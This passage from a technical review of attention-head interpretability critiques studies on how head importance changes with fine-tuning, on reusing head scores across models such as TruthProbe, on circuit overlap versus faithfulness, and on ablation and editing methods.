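In the smaller model, removing the new heads lowered every score, but removing the original model's heads lowered the GPQA and AMC scores more. In the larger model, removing the new heads raised three of the four scores. Each AIME has only 30 problems, so the drop from 30.0 to 26.6 is one problem and the rise from 40.0 to 53.3 is four. The zeros for the TriviaQA heads look like a general breakdown of the model, similar to what Bair and colleagues saw when they removed a universal head.

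In a pilot test on the 1.5B model, Park and colleagues replaced heads' outputs with averages instead of zeros. Removing five new heads this way lowered the AMC score from about 60 to about 50, and so did removing five original ones. These tests don't show that reasoning depends more on the new heads than on the original ones, though the new heads may well be useful.

### Heads that change and heads that matter

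Even if a head stays important, training may have changed what it does. Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, tested whether the parts of a model that change most during training are the ones behind its new behaviour. They used four models with up to seven billion parameters and trained all the weights of each model on one task at a time (classifying sentiment, answering questions or translating).

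To measure change, they compared each head's attention weights before and after training. If a(j) is the weight on token j before and b(j) is the weight after, the change at one position in the text is

D = Σ_j a(j) · log(a(j) / b(j))

which is zero when the weights are identical. They averaged this over positions, examples and the heads in each layer. To measure importance, they used a gradient-based method to score the edges in the trained model, kept the top 400, and added up the scores in each layer.

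Importance was concentrated in a few layers, while changes in attention were spread more evenly. The layers with the largest changes in attention were often not those with the most important edges. The heads that training altered most would therefore be a poor guide to where to intervene, and a large change in a tuned model is not evidence that the base model's important heads have stopped mattering.

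But the study can't show whether the important heads stayed the same, because it averages over whole layers and measures importance only after training. Its training on single tasks is also narrower than instruction tuning.

Another result from Li and colleagues shows how a head can remain important and still contribute to worse performance on another task. They took pairs of dissimilar tasks, trained a model on one, and tested it on the other. Performance on the second task tended to fall more when the two tasks shared more important components. Freezing the shared components during training prevented part of the loss, which suggests that training had adapted them to the first task at the second one's expense. However, freezing any components limits how much a model can change, so the result points to the shared ones only if freezing an equal number of others helps less.

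Instruction tuning may also change how the rest of the model uses information that was already there. Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (*Patches of Nonlinearity*, 2026) studied OLMo-2 models before instruction tuning, after training on example responses, and after further training on preferences. They copied the residual stream at the last token of an instruction into a run without the instruction, and checked whether the model recovered the right answer.

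The base model already formed usable representations of the instruction, but according to Bigoulaeva and colleagues, these did not determine which pathways the later layers used to answer until the model was tuned. The two tuned versions formed them in similar layers, which differed from the base model's. In all the versions, copying two layers together often helped more than the combined gains from copying each one alone. If heads combine in the same way, scoring them one at a time could miss some that matter only together, and a stable list of top heads could hide a change in how they work with the rest of the model.

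## Can head scores from one model be used on another?

Within a model family, a head that scores well in the base model usually scores well in the models trained from it. Using the base model's scores to modify those models has brought mostly small gains, and the most striking gain looks more like a shift towards guessing than an improvement in truthfulness. If two models were trained separately, scores indexed by layer and head number can't be reused until someone has worked out which heads in one model correspond to which in the other.

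### How TruthProbe scores and rescales heads

The fullest study of reusing head scores within a model family is by Choi and colleagues, who presented their method, TruthProbe, at ICML 2026. Scoring only the base model's heads could save a lot of computation, since probing LLaVA-1.5 took 5.6 times as much as probing Vicuna-7B, the language model it was built on, and probing LLaVA-NeXT took 21.8 times as much.

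Each example has a context, a question, and an answer that either agrees with the context or doesn't. The context is a passage of text for language models and usually an image for models that accept images. As in inference-time intervention, Choi and colleagues train a linear probe for each head to tell the two kinds of answer apart. The head's Truth Score is the probe's average accuracy on held-out examples across five splits of the data.

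TruthProbe then multiplies every head's output by a gate:

g(l,i) = 1 + λ · norm(S(l,i))

S is the Truth Score and λ sets the strength of the gate. On most benchmarks, norm subtracts the average score of the head's layer. With λ = 6, a head 10 percentage points more accurate than its layer's average is multiplied by 1.6, and a head 10 points less accurate by 0.4. For POPE, an image benchmark, norm instead rescales each layer's scores to between 0 and 1. λ is only 0.1 to 0.3 there, so the gate lies between 1 and 1.3 and weakens no head.

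The units that TruthProbe scores may not be attention heads. The paper's appendix describes taking the activations after the matrix W_O and splitting them into pieces as long as a head's output. In Vicuna-7B, W_O produces 4,096 numbers, each a sum over all 32 heads in the layer, so a piece of 128 numbers is not the output of any one head. The formula for the gate also adds the rescaled pieces directly to the residual stream, with no W_O in between. If the code does the same, TruthProbe is scoring and rescaling blocks of the residual stream's coordinates. Comparisons within a family would still make sense, because related models share those coordinates, but they would be comparisons of blocks rather than heads.

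### How alike are the scores within a family?

Choi and colleagues compared models by the Pearson correlation of their Truth Scores over all heads. When they probed base language models and their multimodal descendants on matching data, the correlations were between 0.77 and 0.98 in the Vicuna and Qwen2.5 families. Some of the data came from HaluEval, which pairs each question and passage with a correct answer and a false one written by ChatGPT. The rest came from PhD, a dataset in which a text description contradicts an image. On PhD, the base models had to rely on the description and the multimodal models on the image.

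In a harder comparison, they probed Vicuna-7B on text and its LLaVA descendants on images from a different dataset. The correlations fell to between 0.51 and 0.64. The correlations between Vicuna-7B and the unrelated Mistral-7B were only 0.04 to 0.08.

The mid-range correlations are hard to interpret because the model, the dataset and the kind of context all changed together. Vicuna's scores on two different datasets might correlate at only about 0.6, in which case a similar correlation between Vicuna and the LLaVA models would be as high as could be expected. *A Broader Look into MLLM's Retrieval Heads* (2026) uses a cleaner design that varies the kind of evidence within one model and compares related models on the same text task.

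Choi and colleagues explain the inheritance by how little the weights change. They measured the distance between two models' attention weights with the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared differences:

‖W − W′‖ = √( Σ (W_ij − W′_ij)² )

The average difference in weights was about 0.03 between Vicuna-7B and the LLaVA models and about 1.01 between Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B. The first figure is good evidence for the general explanation, since heads whose weights hardly change will probably keep doing the same thing. The second adds less than it seems to, because shuffling the heads within each layer of Vicuna would also produce weights far from the original's, yet the model would behave identically.

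They also argue that truthful heads survive because they lie in the layers that change least. Most of the weight change is in the early layers, while 16 of the 20 highest-scoring heads in LLaVA-1.5 are in layers 10 to 31. But those 22 layers contain 69% of the heads in the 32-layer model, so if 20 heads were drawn at random, at least 16 would fall there about one time in five. A better test would check whether the heads whose weights changed most also had the largest changes in score.

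*Inherited Heads* (2026) tests reuse more directly, on models that process audio. The researchers gave a text-only model six transcribed passages and a question about one of them, ranked its heads, and used the top 100 positions unchanged in an audio model. On Qwen2-Audio, these heads scored within 0.008 of heads chosen on audio. The text model was a relative of Qwen2-Audio, not its exact starting point, so the two models' weights differed. Ultravox's language part was frozen during audio training, so its inherited heads are identical to the text model's, and their success is little evidence that selected heads remain useful after further training.

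### Are the probes reading the length of the answer?

A high correlation shows that two models' heads carry the same information, but not that the information is about truth. It could be about answer length. *Chainpoll* (2023) reports that in HaluEval's question-answering data, false answers average 66 characters and correct ones 14. About 90% of the correct answers are under 25 characters, compared with 5% of the false ones. In the example pair that Choi and colleagues print, the correct answer is a name and the false one is a whole sentence.

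The imbalance comes from how the dataset was made. In *HaluEval*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) told ChatGPT that a false answer could be only about five words longer than the correct one, which still allows it to be several times as long when the correct answer is one or two words. A head that tracks the length of the answer so far could therefore get a high Truth Score without any information about the passage.

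Other researchers have found the same weakness in work on detecting hallucinations. Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, built a score from the wording of the answers alone. It reached 0.98 on HaluEval, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that simple measures of answer length rival several published detectors.

The results on PhD are easier to trust, because its answers are "yes" or "no" and their length can't reveal which is correct. Correlations on PhD were still at least 0.77, so the inheritance is probably not just about length. But the scores that TruthProbe uses to change language models all come from only 292 HaluEval examples.

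### Does reuse make language models more truthful?

Choi and colleagues first tested the scores on the rest of HaluEval. The model sees a passage, a question and one answer, chosen at random from a correct and a false one, and judges whether the answer is hallucinated. Guessing gives 50% accuracy. With head scores from each model's base model, accuracy rose from 34.90% to 37.35% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 38.89% to 48.47% in Vicuna-7B.

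All of these figures are below 50%, which is strange. A strong bias towards one verdict can't explain this alone, since a model that always gave the same verdict would be right half the time. Either the models' verdicts are reversed or the scoring counts unusable replies as errors. The second seems more likely, because Alpaca, another early open model, scored 6.7% on this task in the original HaluEval tests, and it is hard to score that low just by choosing wrongly between two options. Vicuna-7B scored 60.3% in those tests, far above its starting point here, so the prompt or the scoring must have differed.

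The published precision and recall show what the gate did to the verdicts. Recall, r, is the share of positive cases that receive a positive verdict, and precision, p, is the share of positive verdicts that are correct. When half the cases are positive, the share of negative cases that receive a positive verdict is

f = r · (1 − p) / p

and accuracy is (r + 1 − f) / 2. These formulas reproduce the reported accuracies to within about 0.1 points. A model that can tell the two kinds of answer apart should have a much higher r than f. All figures are percentages:

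| Model | Source of the scores | Accuracy | Positive verdicts on positive cases (r) | Positive verdicts on negative cases (f) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | No gate | 38.9 | 9 | 32 |
| Vicuna-7B | Vicuna-7B | 38.5 | 25 | 48 |
| Vicuna-7B | Llama 2-7B (base) | 48.5 | 69 | 72 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | No gate | 34.9 | 13 | 43 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B (base) | 37.4 | 13 | 38 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | No gate | 27.7 | 42 | 87 |
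| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | 35.0 | 57 | 87 |

With Llama 2's scores, Vicuna gives a positive verdict about 70% of the time, whether the correct verdict is positive or negative. Its accuracy rose by almost ten points, from worse than guessing to about as good as guessing. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 13 to 57, but giving more positive verdicts tends to raise F1. Two newer models also do about as well as guessing when gated with their own scores. Qwen3-8B reaches 48.9% accuracy and InternLM3-8B 50.4%, and both give positive verdicts at almost the same rate whether the correct verdict is positive or negative.

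Choi and colleagues point out that Llama 2's scores helped Vicuna more than Vicuna's own did. But they used a higher λ with Llama 2's scores (6.0) than with Vicuna's (4.5), so the difference may come from the strength of the gate rather than the source of the scores.

One result does show the gate distinguishing positive from negative cases. With 2,920 probing examples instead of 292, the gate raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy to 58.9%, with positive verdicts in 92% of positive cases and 74% of negative ones. The paper presents this as a sign that the method is robust to the amount of data, but 292 examples gave 34.7% on the same test questions, so the amount seems to matter a great deal. The transfer to instruction-tuned models would be worth repeating with the larger set.

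Another test applied HaluEval's scores to TruthfulQA, where the model gets no context and has to rely on its own knowledge. GPT-5.1 graded the answers of Llama 2-7B-Chat. Truthfulness was 56.4% without a gate, 56.9% with the base model's scores and 55.4% with the chat model's own. The standard deviation over three runs was as high as 0.7 points, so there is no clear gain. Inference-time intervention reached 57.6%, but it had the advantage of using heads chosen on TruthfulQA.

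### Results on models that accept images

POPE asks whether a particular object is in an image. CHAIR checks the captions a model writes for objects that aren't there. The table gives accuracy on POPE's questions about COCO, a standard collection of photographs, and the percentage of captions with at least one invented object, where lower is better:

| Model | POPE, no gate | POPE, base model's scores | POPE, own scores | CHAIR, no gate | CHAIR, base model's scores | CHAIR, own scores |
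|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 86.9 | 86.7 | 86.8 | 23.0 | 17.4 | 21.6 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 87.7 | 88.3 | 88.2 | 13.4 | 11.2 | 12.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-Instruct | 87.6 | 88.1 | 88.1 | 13.2 | 12.2 | 7.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-Omni | 85.1 | 87.3 | 87.1 | 11.4 | 10.8 | 11.0 |

On POPE, the base model's scores work as well as the descendant's own, but neither helps much. The gate mainly makes the models answer "yes" more often. Half of POPE's questions are about objects that are present, so we can calculate the error rates from accuracy and recall. On a second set of images, LLaVA-1.5 with the gate correctly answered "yes" for 90.1% of the objects that were present, up from 87.8%, but it also wrongly answered "yes" for 18.7% of the objects that were absent, up from 15.2%. These wrong "yes" answers are the kind of hallucination the method is meant to reduce, yet they increased for LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-NeXT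 and Qwen2.5-VL-Instruct on both sets of images.

The CHAIR results are more encouraging for LLaVA-1.5, where 28 fewer captions out of 500 contained an invented object. For Qwen2.5-VL-Instruct, the base model's scores reduced that number by only five. A robustness test in the same paper gives 13.2% for what appears to be the same setting, which would mean no improvement. The model's own scores helped much more. With Qwen2.5-VL-Omni, the share of captions with an invented object fell slightly, but the share of all mentioned objects that were invented rose from 5.3% to 5.9%. CHAIR also favours cautious captions that mention only the most obvious things, so a count of the real objects mentioned would help interpret these gains.

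Choi and colleagues report a few larger gains elsewhere. Scores from Mistral-7B-Instruct raised the accuracy of LLaVA-Med, a medical model built on it, from 48.8% to 55.0% on 500 questions about lung scans. On GQA, a test of reasoning about images, Qwen2.5-VL-Omni rose from 11.4% to 46.9%. The closely related Qwen2.5-VL-Instruct scored 57.7% without a gate, so the Omni model had probably been failing to answer in the expected form, and the gate probably corrected this.

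### What would count as a fair control?

Choi and colleagues tested whether the scores matter by replacing λ · norm(S) with a random number between −1 and 1 for each head. This lowered accuracy on POPE in both LLaVA models, and they conclude that the gate has to follow the Truth Scores.

But the random gate ranges from 0 to 2, while TruthProbe's gate for LLaVA-1.5 on POPE ranges only from 1 to 1.2, so the control disturbs the model far more, switching some heads almost off and doubling others. Even so, LLaVA-1.5 lost less than a point. On the second set of images, it scored 85.6% with the random gate, 85.7% with TruthProbe and 86.3% with no gate.

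A matched control would shuffle the Truth Scores among the heads within each layer and keep λ the same, so the gates would have the same sizes and only their assignment to heads would change. A second control could multiply every head by the average gate, because TruthProbe strengthens attention as a whole relative to the MLPs on POPE. Mistral-7B has the same number of layers and heads as Vicuna-7B, so its scores could be used directly in the LLaVA models. If they worked as well as Vicuna's, shared descent would not explain the improvement.

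Reusing a base model's scores also saves less work than "probe once" suggests. It avoids training new probes, but every descendant still needs labelled examples and repeated test runs to choose λ and the form of norm. Choi and colleagues chose both separately for each model by trying values on 20% of the data. For CHAIR, λ ranged from 4.5 to 7.5.

### Why head numbers mean nothing across separate training runs

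The order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so a layer with 32 heads has 32!, or about 2.6 × 10³⁵, orderings that all compute the same thing. *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (2025) proves a version of this that also allows reordering inside each head. There is no reason to expect two separate training runs to produce the same ordering.

In Mistral-7B, each group of four heads shares its keys and values, and *LEMON* (2026) notes that any reordering of heads must keep each group together. That still leaves about 4 × 10¹⁵ possible orders per layer. Layers themselves can't be swapped, because each one works on the results of those before it.

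The near-zero correlation between Vicuna and Mistral is therefore much weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose we shuffled the heads within each layer of Vicuna and correlated the new list of scores with the old one. The model would be the same, but the correlation would drop, on average, to roughly

variance of the layer averages / variance of all the scores

If all layers had the same average, that would be about zero. Choi and colleagues conclude that truthful heads are organised differently in each lineage. But their comparison would give much the same result if the two models had identical heads in a different order.

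### Do separate training runs produce the same kinds of heads?

*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) compares several training runs of the same two-layer design, each with a different random seed. Every run developed one or two induction heads and one or two heads that attend to the previous token. In one run the induction head was head 0 of the second layer, and in another it was head 6.

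*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) finds that in the Pythia models, heads that attend to the previous token appeared at about the same point in every training run, after roughly 1,000 steps. Their positions varied a lot between runs, including which layer they were in, so matching heads only within the same layer can miss counterparts.

The most systematic study is by Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*. They trained 26 small designs from scratch, most of them 50 times with different seeds. They identified a head's counterpart by where it attends. If A_h(p) is head h's table of attention weights on prompt p, its stability is

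stability(h) = average over other runs of [ max over heads j in the same layer of ( average over p of cos(A_h(p), A_j(p)) ) ]

A stability of 1 means that every other run has a head in that layer with the same attention pattern. In a model with eight layers of eight heads, stability fell from about 1.0 in the first layer to 0.70 in the fifth. The drop in the middle layers was larger in deeper models and with longer prompts. This is a problem for transfer because interventions often act on heads in those layers. Training with AdamW, an optimiser that keeps the weights smaller, made heads more stable with almost no change in how well the models predicted text.

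This measure probably overstates how consistent the early and late layers are across runs. Bali and colleagues found that heads within those layers resemble one another, so any of them will easily match some head in another run. Several heads can also match the same counterpart. Middle-layer heads are more distinctive, so good matches are harder to find even if the runs are equally consistent. A one-to-one matching, compared with the similarity between different heads in the same run, would separate consistency across runs from similarity within a layer.

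Bali and colleagues found that the residual stream was more stable than the heads, although they used a different similarity measure for it. Separate runs may produce similar overall results while dividing the work among their heads differently. Anand and colleagues' comparison of retrieval heads is consistent with this, since their three models used different groups of heads but were partly vulnerable on the same tasks. However, the models in the stability study have at most 124 million parameters, and nobody has repeated it with dozens of training runs at the size of Llama or Qwen.

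### Matching heads by what they do

Before reusing head scores between unrelated models, a researcher would need to match each head in one model to a head in the other. Methods for merging separately trained networks already do this. *Merging Text Transformer Models from Different Initializations* (2024) runs both models on the same text and correlates their internal features. For every possible pair of heads, it finds the best alignment of their features and measures the fit, then chooses the overall matching with the best total fit. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) also rotates the whole residual stream of one model to fit the other's, and can match heads by their weights or learn the matching through training.

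Choi and colleagues tried a simpler alignment between Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B. Each head's probe has 128 weights, so each model gives a table X with 1,024 rows, one per head. After centring the rows and scaling them to equal length, they looked for the single rotation R that brings Vicuna's rows as close as possible to Mistral's:

M = X_Vicunaᵀ · X_Mistral = U Σ Vᵀ, and R = U Vᵀ

The middle step is a singular value decomposition, which splits M into two rotations and a set of stretches. R keeps only the rotations. They applied R to Vicuna's probes, tested the rotated probes on Mistral's activations, and correlated the resulting accuracies with Mistral's Truth Scores. The Pearson correlation rose from 0.10 to 0.31.

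They interpret this as evidence that the two families share some of their truthfulness signal but represent it in different coordinates. That may be true, but the experiment has two weaknesses. First, it pairs row 1 with row 1 and row 2 with row 2, so it relies on head numbers, which have no common meaning across the models. Second, the rotated probes are applied to Mistral's activations, so they will tend to do better wherever Mistral's signal is easy to detect. This could produce a correlation with Mistral's scores even if Vicuna's ranking of heads contributed nothing.

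Shuffling Vicuna's rows before computing R would test whether the alignment finds a real correspondence between heads. If the correlation still rose to about 0.3, the alignment would have found none. Even at face value, a correlation of 0.31 means that one set of scores accounts for only about 10% of the variance in the other. Computing R also requires Mistral's own probes, which already provide Mistral's Truth Scores.

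*LEMON* avoids matching heads across models. It trains a monitor for misbehaviour on the attention patterns of several models, and the monitor's output doesn't depend on the order of the heads. The monitor can therefore run on a new model without a list of which heads to read, but it doesn't identify heads to intervene on.

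## What does high or low overlap show about shared circuitry?

Overlap alone shows little about whether two tasks share a circuit. Experiments have found high overlap between tasks that use different mechanisms and low overlap between tasks that use the same one. Running one task with the components selected for another is a better test, but it can mislead too.

### Similar circuits can behave differently

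Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, compared overlap with faithfulness, which measures how well a circuit reproduces the whole model's behaviour. Each normal prompt has a corrupted partner that calls for a different answer. "The keys on the cabinet" should continue with "are", for example, and "The key on the cabinet" with "is". The researchers run the model on the normal prompt but give every connection outside the circuit its value from the corrupted one. If m is the model's score in this mixed run, b its score on the normal prompt and b′ its score on the corrupted prompt, then

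faithfulness = (m − b′) / (b − b′)

A circuit that does the whole job scores 1, and one that contributes nothing scores 0.

One study extracted circuits of heads and MLPs for nine tasks in GPT-2 small and ran each circuit on the other tasks. Overall, the correlation between overlap and cross-task faithfulness was 0.86 for nodes and 0.83 for edges. But much of that correlation comes from pairs of circuits that have almost nothing in common and rarely do each other's tasks. For pairs with intermediate overlap, the amount of overlap predicted little about cross-task faithfulness.

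One task was to name the country after a prompt such as "Tirana, the capital of", and another was to name a category after "diamonds, and other". The circuits for these tasks had a Jaccard similarity of 0.58. The category circuit scored 0.61 on the capitals task, while the capitals circuit scored 0.2 on the category task. The circuits for two number tasks had a similarity of 0.64 and transferred well in both directions.

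Jaccard similarity is the same in both directions, so it can't capture a one-way relationship. The category circuit was also much larger, which probably helped it with other tasks. Hanna and colleagues also measured the share of one circuit that the other contained. This measure reflected the effect of size but made several unrelated pairs look too similar.

Two circuits for the same task can overlap heavily and still perform very differently. In completing the sentence about Mary and John, one automatically extracted circuit contained at least 90% of the components in a circuit worked out by hand, but its faithfulness was zero. Overlap counts every component equally, but a circuit may depend heavily on a few of them. On subject-verb agreement, a faster extraction method probably failed because it missed one connection, from the input to the first MLP. Similarly, two lists of 32 heads could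 share 29 and differ in the three that matter most.

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, found that overlap is just as uninformative for variants of one task, such as the same kind of sentence in active and passive form. They ran each variant's circuit on the other variant, for 136 pairs in three models:

| Result | Pairs | Median Jaccard similarity of edges |
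|---|---|---|
| Both circuits transfer | 43 | 0.54 |
| Only one transfers | 86 | 0.55 |
| Neither transfers | 7 | 0.45 |

Overlap does not help distinguish the first group from the second. The third group has lower overlap, but it includes only seven pairs.

Cross-task faithfulness has a weakness of its own, which Rai and colleagues exposed by extracting one circuit from a mixture of two tasks. Half the examples were additions and half were entity-binding questions, in which the model must say which object is in which box. These are the faithfulness scores in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

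| Circuit extracted from | Addition | Entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Both, mixed equally | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit does both addition and entity binding, but neither single-task circuit can do the other task. Of the mixed circuit's edges, 28% were in both single-task circuits, 15% were only in the addition circuit, and 55% were only in the entity-binding circuit. It seems to work on both tasks because it contains a separate mechanism for each. A head set selected on several tasks at once could work on all of them for the same reason.

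### High overlap without a shared mechanism

Some components matter for almost everything a model does, so they will be selected even for unrelated tasks. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) measured this overlap in five models on six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and school science questions. They defined a task's circuit as the heads and MLPs that ranked in the top 10% on at least half of its examples. When they ranked components by a gradient-based score, circuits for two different tasks had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.56.

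They then set circuits to zero and calculated

specificity gap = accuracy lost without the task's own circuit − average accuracy lost without another task's circuit

The gap was only 0.7 percentage points with the gradient-based score and 5.4 with a second score. For most tasks, removing the circuit did more damage than removing random components of the same types, so the circuits mattered, but they mattered about as much for other tasks as for their own.

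The result depends heavily on what counts as a component. When Li and Subramani built circuits from individual MLP neurons, the gaps rose to 29.4 and 26.8 points, and circuits for different tasks hardly overlapped, except those for two closely related sets of science questions. But few neurons recurred even across examples of the same task.

Whole MLPs account for much of the high overlap, so these results don't apply directly to lists of heads. In the Gemma 2 models, over 90% of the components selected with the gradient-based score were MLPs. Gemma-2-2B has 26 MLPs and 208 heads. If two circuits of 23 components each contain 22 of the 26 MLPs, they must share at least 18 MLPs, regardless of the tasks. Their Jaccard similarity would be at least 0.64 even if they had no heads in common.

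A few heads appear on every list, though. In Llama-3.2-3B, the six circuits shared 17 components, including three heads. One of these heads gave 7.9 times as much attention to the marker at the start of the text as to the rest of the prompt. Researchers call such a head an attention sink, and it is unlikely to do anything specific to addition or science questions.

To locate task-specific effects, Li and Subramani split each pair of circuits into a shared part and two parts exclusive to one task, then removed each part separately. Removing the shared part hurt performance most on every task except addition. Only the components exclusive to addition had a clearly task-specific effect. Removing them eliminated 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. This result is much more useful than an overlap score because it shows whether the differences between two circuits affect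 performance.

Related tasks can also share heads that carry different information for each task. Pandey found that sycophancy about facts and agreement on opinions used many of the same heads but nearly unrelated directions. Overlap can also be higher because the selected heads cluster in the same layers, or because the score favours heads with large outputs on any prompt. Pandey controlled for output size with random heads whose output matrices had the same norm as those of the selected heads.

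### Are the selected heads specific to the task?

Even if the same heads consistently rank highest for a task, and removing them does far more damage than removing random heads, the model might need those heads for everything, not just that task. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, distinguishes task-specific heads from generally necessary ones in GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads.

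In the main task, copying, the model sees four words, then the first three again, and must produce the fourth. Huang set each head's output to zero in turn and measured how much the log-probability of the right word fell. He used half of the 200 examples to select the top five heads and the other half to test them.

The ranking was stable, with a Spearman correlation of 0.974 between the two halves, but all the prompts follow one template, so it may be less stable with other wordings. On the test half, removing one of the selected heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 nats on average, which cuts its probability by about a third. The average drop was 0.029 nats for random heads and 0.051 nats for other heads in the same layers. None of the 1,000 draws from either control group produced a drop as large as that of the selected heads (p = 0.001).

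For specificity, Huang subtracted the effect of removing the same heads on an arithmetic task:

specificity = effect on copying − effect on arithmetic

Specificity was 0.139 nats, compared with an average of 0.011 for random sets of heads. About 8% of the random sets did at least as well (p = 0.078), so the difference is not significant at the usual 5% level. In a larger run with 500 examples per task, which Huang had committed to reporting whatever the outcome, specificity fell to 0.056 nats (p = 0.274).

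The first run's figures imply that the selected heads lowered the log-probability on arithmetic by about 0.27 nats, two thirds of their effect on copying. GPT-2 small already got none of the sums right, so the drop can't be the loss of an ability to add. General disruption is a better explanation, especially as four of the five heads are in the first two layers, where a change affects almost everything later in the model.

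The same procedure found task-specific heads in DistilGPT2, a smaller related model, where specificity was 0.492 nats (p = 0.001). The test can therefore detect such heads, which makes the weak result in GPT-2 small informative. But that result comes from a single comparison task, and Huang used only zero ablation. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) explain in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* that a head's output is rarely zero in normal use. Setting it to zero can therefore do damage simply because the later layers receive unfamiliar input. Replacing the output with its value on another prompt largely avoids this problem.

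Huang recommends three controls for ablation studies. The first is to check that the code removes the intended head and nothing else. The second is to use a continuous measure such as log-probability, because accuracy can't fall below zero and, when near 100%, may fail to show a large loss of confidence. The third is to compare the selected heads with matched random heads on data not used for the selection.

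Three of Huang's five heads are in the first layer, so their matched controls have to be three different heads from the other nine in that layer. If each control were drawn independently, the same head could be drawn more than once, and a selected head could end up in the control group.

Huang also removed only one head at a time, in both the selected and random sets, so backup heads could have hidden the importance of some heads.

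### Low overlap with a shared mechanism

Backup heads, selection noise and the scoring method can all give two tasks different lists of heads even when the tasks share a mechanism. The scoring method can matter more than the task. When Li and Subramani applied their two scores to the same task, the resulting circuits had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.23, less than half the similarity between circuits for two different tasks under the gradient-based score.

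A coding mistake can have the same effect. Huang found an existing program that removed a head by zeroing part of the attention output after the matrix W_O, where the outputs of all the heads have already been summed. Its scores had a correlation of 0.057 with the correct ones, and the two top-five lists had no heads in common, although the model, task and data were identical.

The best evidence that different circuits may share a mechanism comes from the 2025 study by Hanna and colleagues, which follows up their earlier work with five larger models and ten tasks. Five tasks test formal language skills such as grammar, and the other five test functional skills such as reasoning and factual knowledge. Circuits for formal tasks overlapped as little with one another as with circuits for functional tasks, roughly speaking. Judged by overlap, there is no common set of language components. But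 the formal circuits performed other formal tasks better than functional ones. Hanna and colleagues cautiously conclude that formal tasks may share mechanisms even though their circuits overlap little.

When overlap and cross-task faithfulness are both low, the case for separate mechanisms is stronger. In *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) report that the circuits for arithmetic and grammar were largely separate on both measures in five models with two to eight billion parameters. Sums written in digits and sums written in words had fairly similar circuits, but doing a sum and spelling it out did not, even though both prompts contained the same expression.

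Another comparison used two tasks that seem to need the same kind of analysis. In one, the model must identify which part of an expression such as 6 + 2 × 5 is calculated first. In the other, it must identify the main word of the smallest phrase in a short sentence. Neither task's circuit could do the other task.

Kisako and colleagues warn that low overlap doesn't necessarily mean the mechanisms are independent, because a few very influential edges may serve several tasks. A transfer test can also exaggerate what two tasks share if the circuits are larger than necessary. The spelling circuits did better on other tasks when every circuit contained 2.5% of the edges than when they contained only as many as they needed to reach a faithfulness of 0.85. The 2.5% circuits probably included edges that spelling doesn't require.

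### Where information is found and where edits work

Many methods in this field are based on the assumption that the best place to change information in a model is where the model holds it. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption for facts, using MLPs in GPT-J instead of attention heads.

They located each fact with causal tracing. This method adds noise to the subject of a prompt, for example the university's name in "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in", so that the model no longer answers "Spain". It then restores the original output of a few neighbouring layers and measures how much of the probability of "Spain" returns. A large recovery suggests that those layers carry the fact. Separately, Hase and colleagues used an editing method called ROME, which changes the weights of one MLP, to make the model answer "Sweden"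 instead. They scored each edit by

rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

where p is the probability of the new answer.

If facts were easiest to change where they are stored, edits should work best in layers with a strong tracing effect. Over 652 facts, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13 at layer 6, the usual layer for such edits, and close to zero in most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

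Part of the reason may be that the edits nearly always worked. The average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% in every other layer tested except the last, which leaves little variation for tracing to explain. But this can't be the whole reason. Hase and colleagues tried four editing methods on five versions of the problem, including erasing and strengthening facts. In these experiments, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. That left more for tracing to explain, but it still added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most when the edit had to work on the same kind of noisy prompt that tracing uses.

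Information about a fact may build up over many layers, so that an edit in one layer can override what the others contribute. Tracing and editing can both be correct even when they point to different layers, because tracing shows where the information is during normal processing, while editing shows where a change can alter the answer.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found a similar gap for attention heads. They applied inference-time intervention to the 16 heads of Alpaca-7B with the most accurate probes. This improved answers to TruthfulQA questions more than intervening on random heads did (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), which looks like strong evidence that the selected heads are special.

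When they then trained the edits, random sets of 16 heads often worked as well as the selected set, and both came close to training the output matrices in every layer. Of 24 random heads edited one at a time, five worked as well as training all the output matrices, and none of the five had high probe accuracy.

Wang and Veitch suggest that the selected heads looked special because the same activations determined both the choice of heads and the vectors. If a probe can't separate true from false answers at some head, the average difference between their activations is probably noisy there too. The random heads may have been good places to intervene but failed because their vectors were poor.

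However, their trained edits are less local than they appear. The edit adds a vector b only at the chosen heads, but multiplies it by a strength that depends on the input:

strength = a · o

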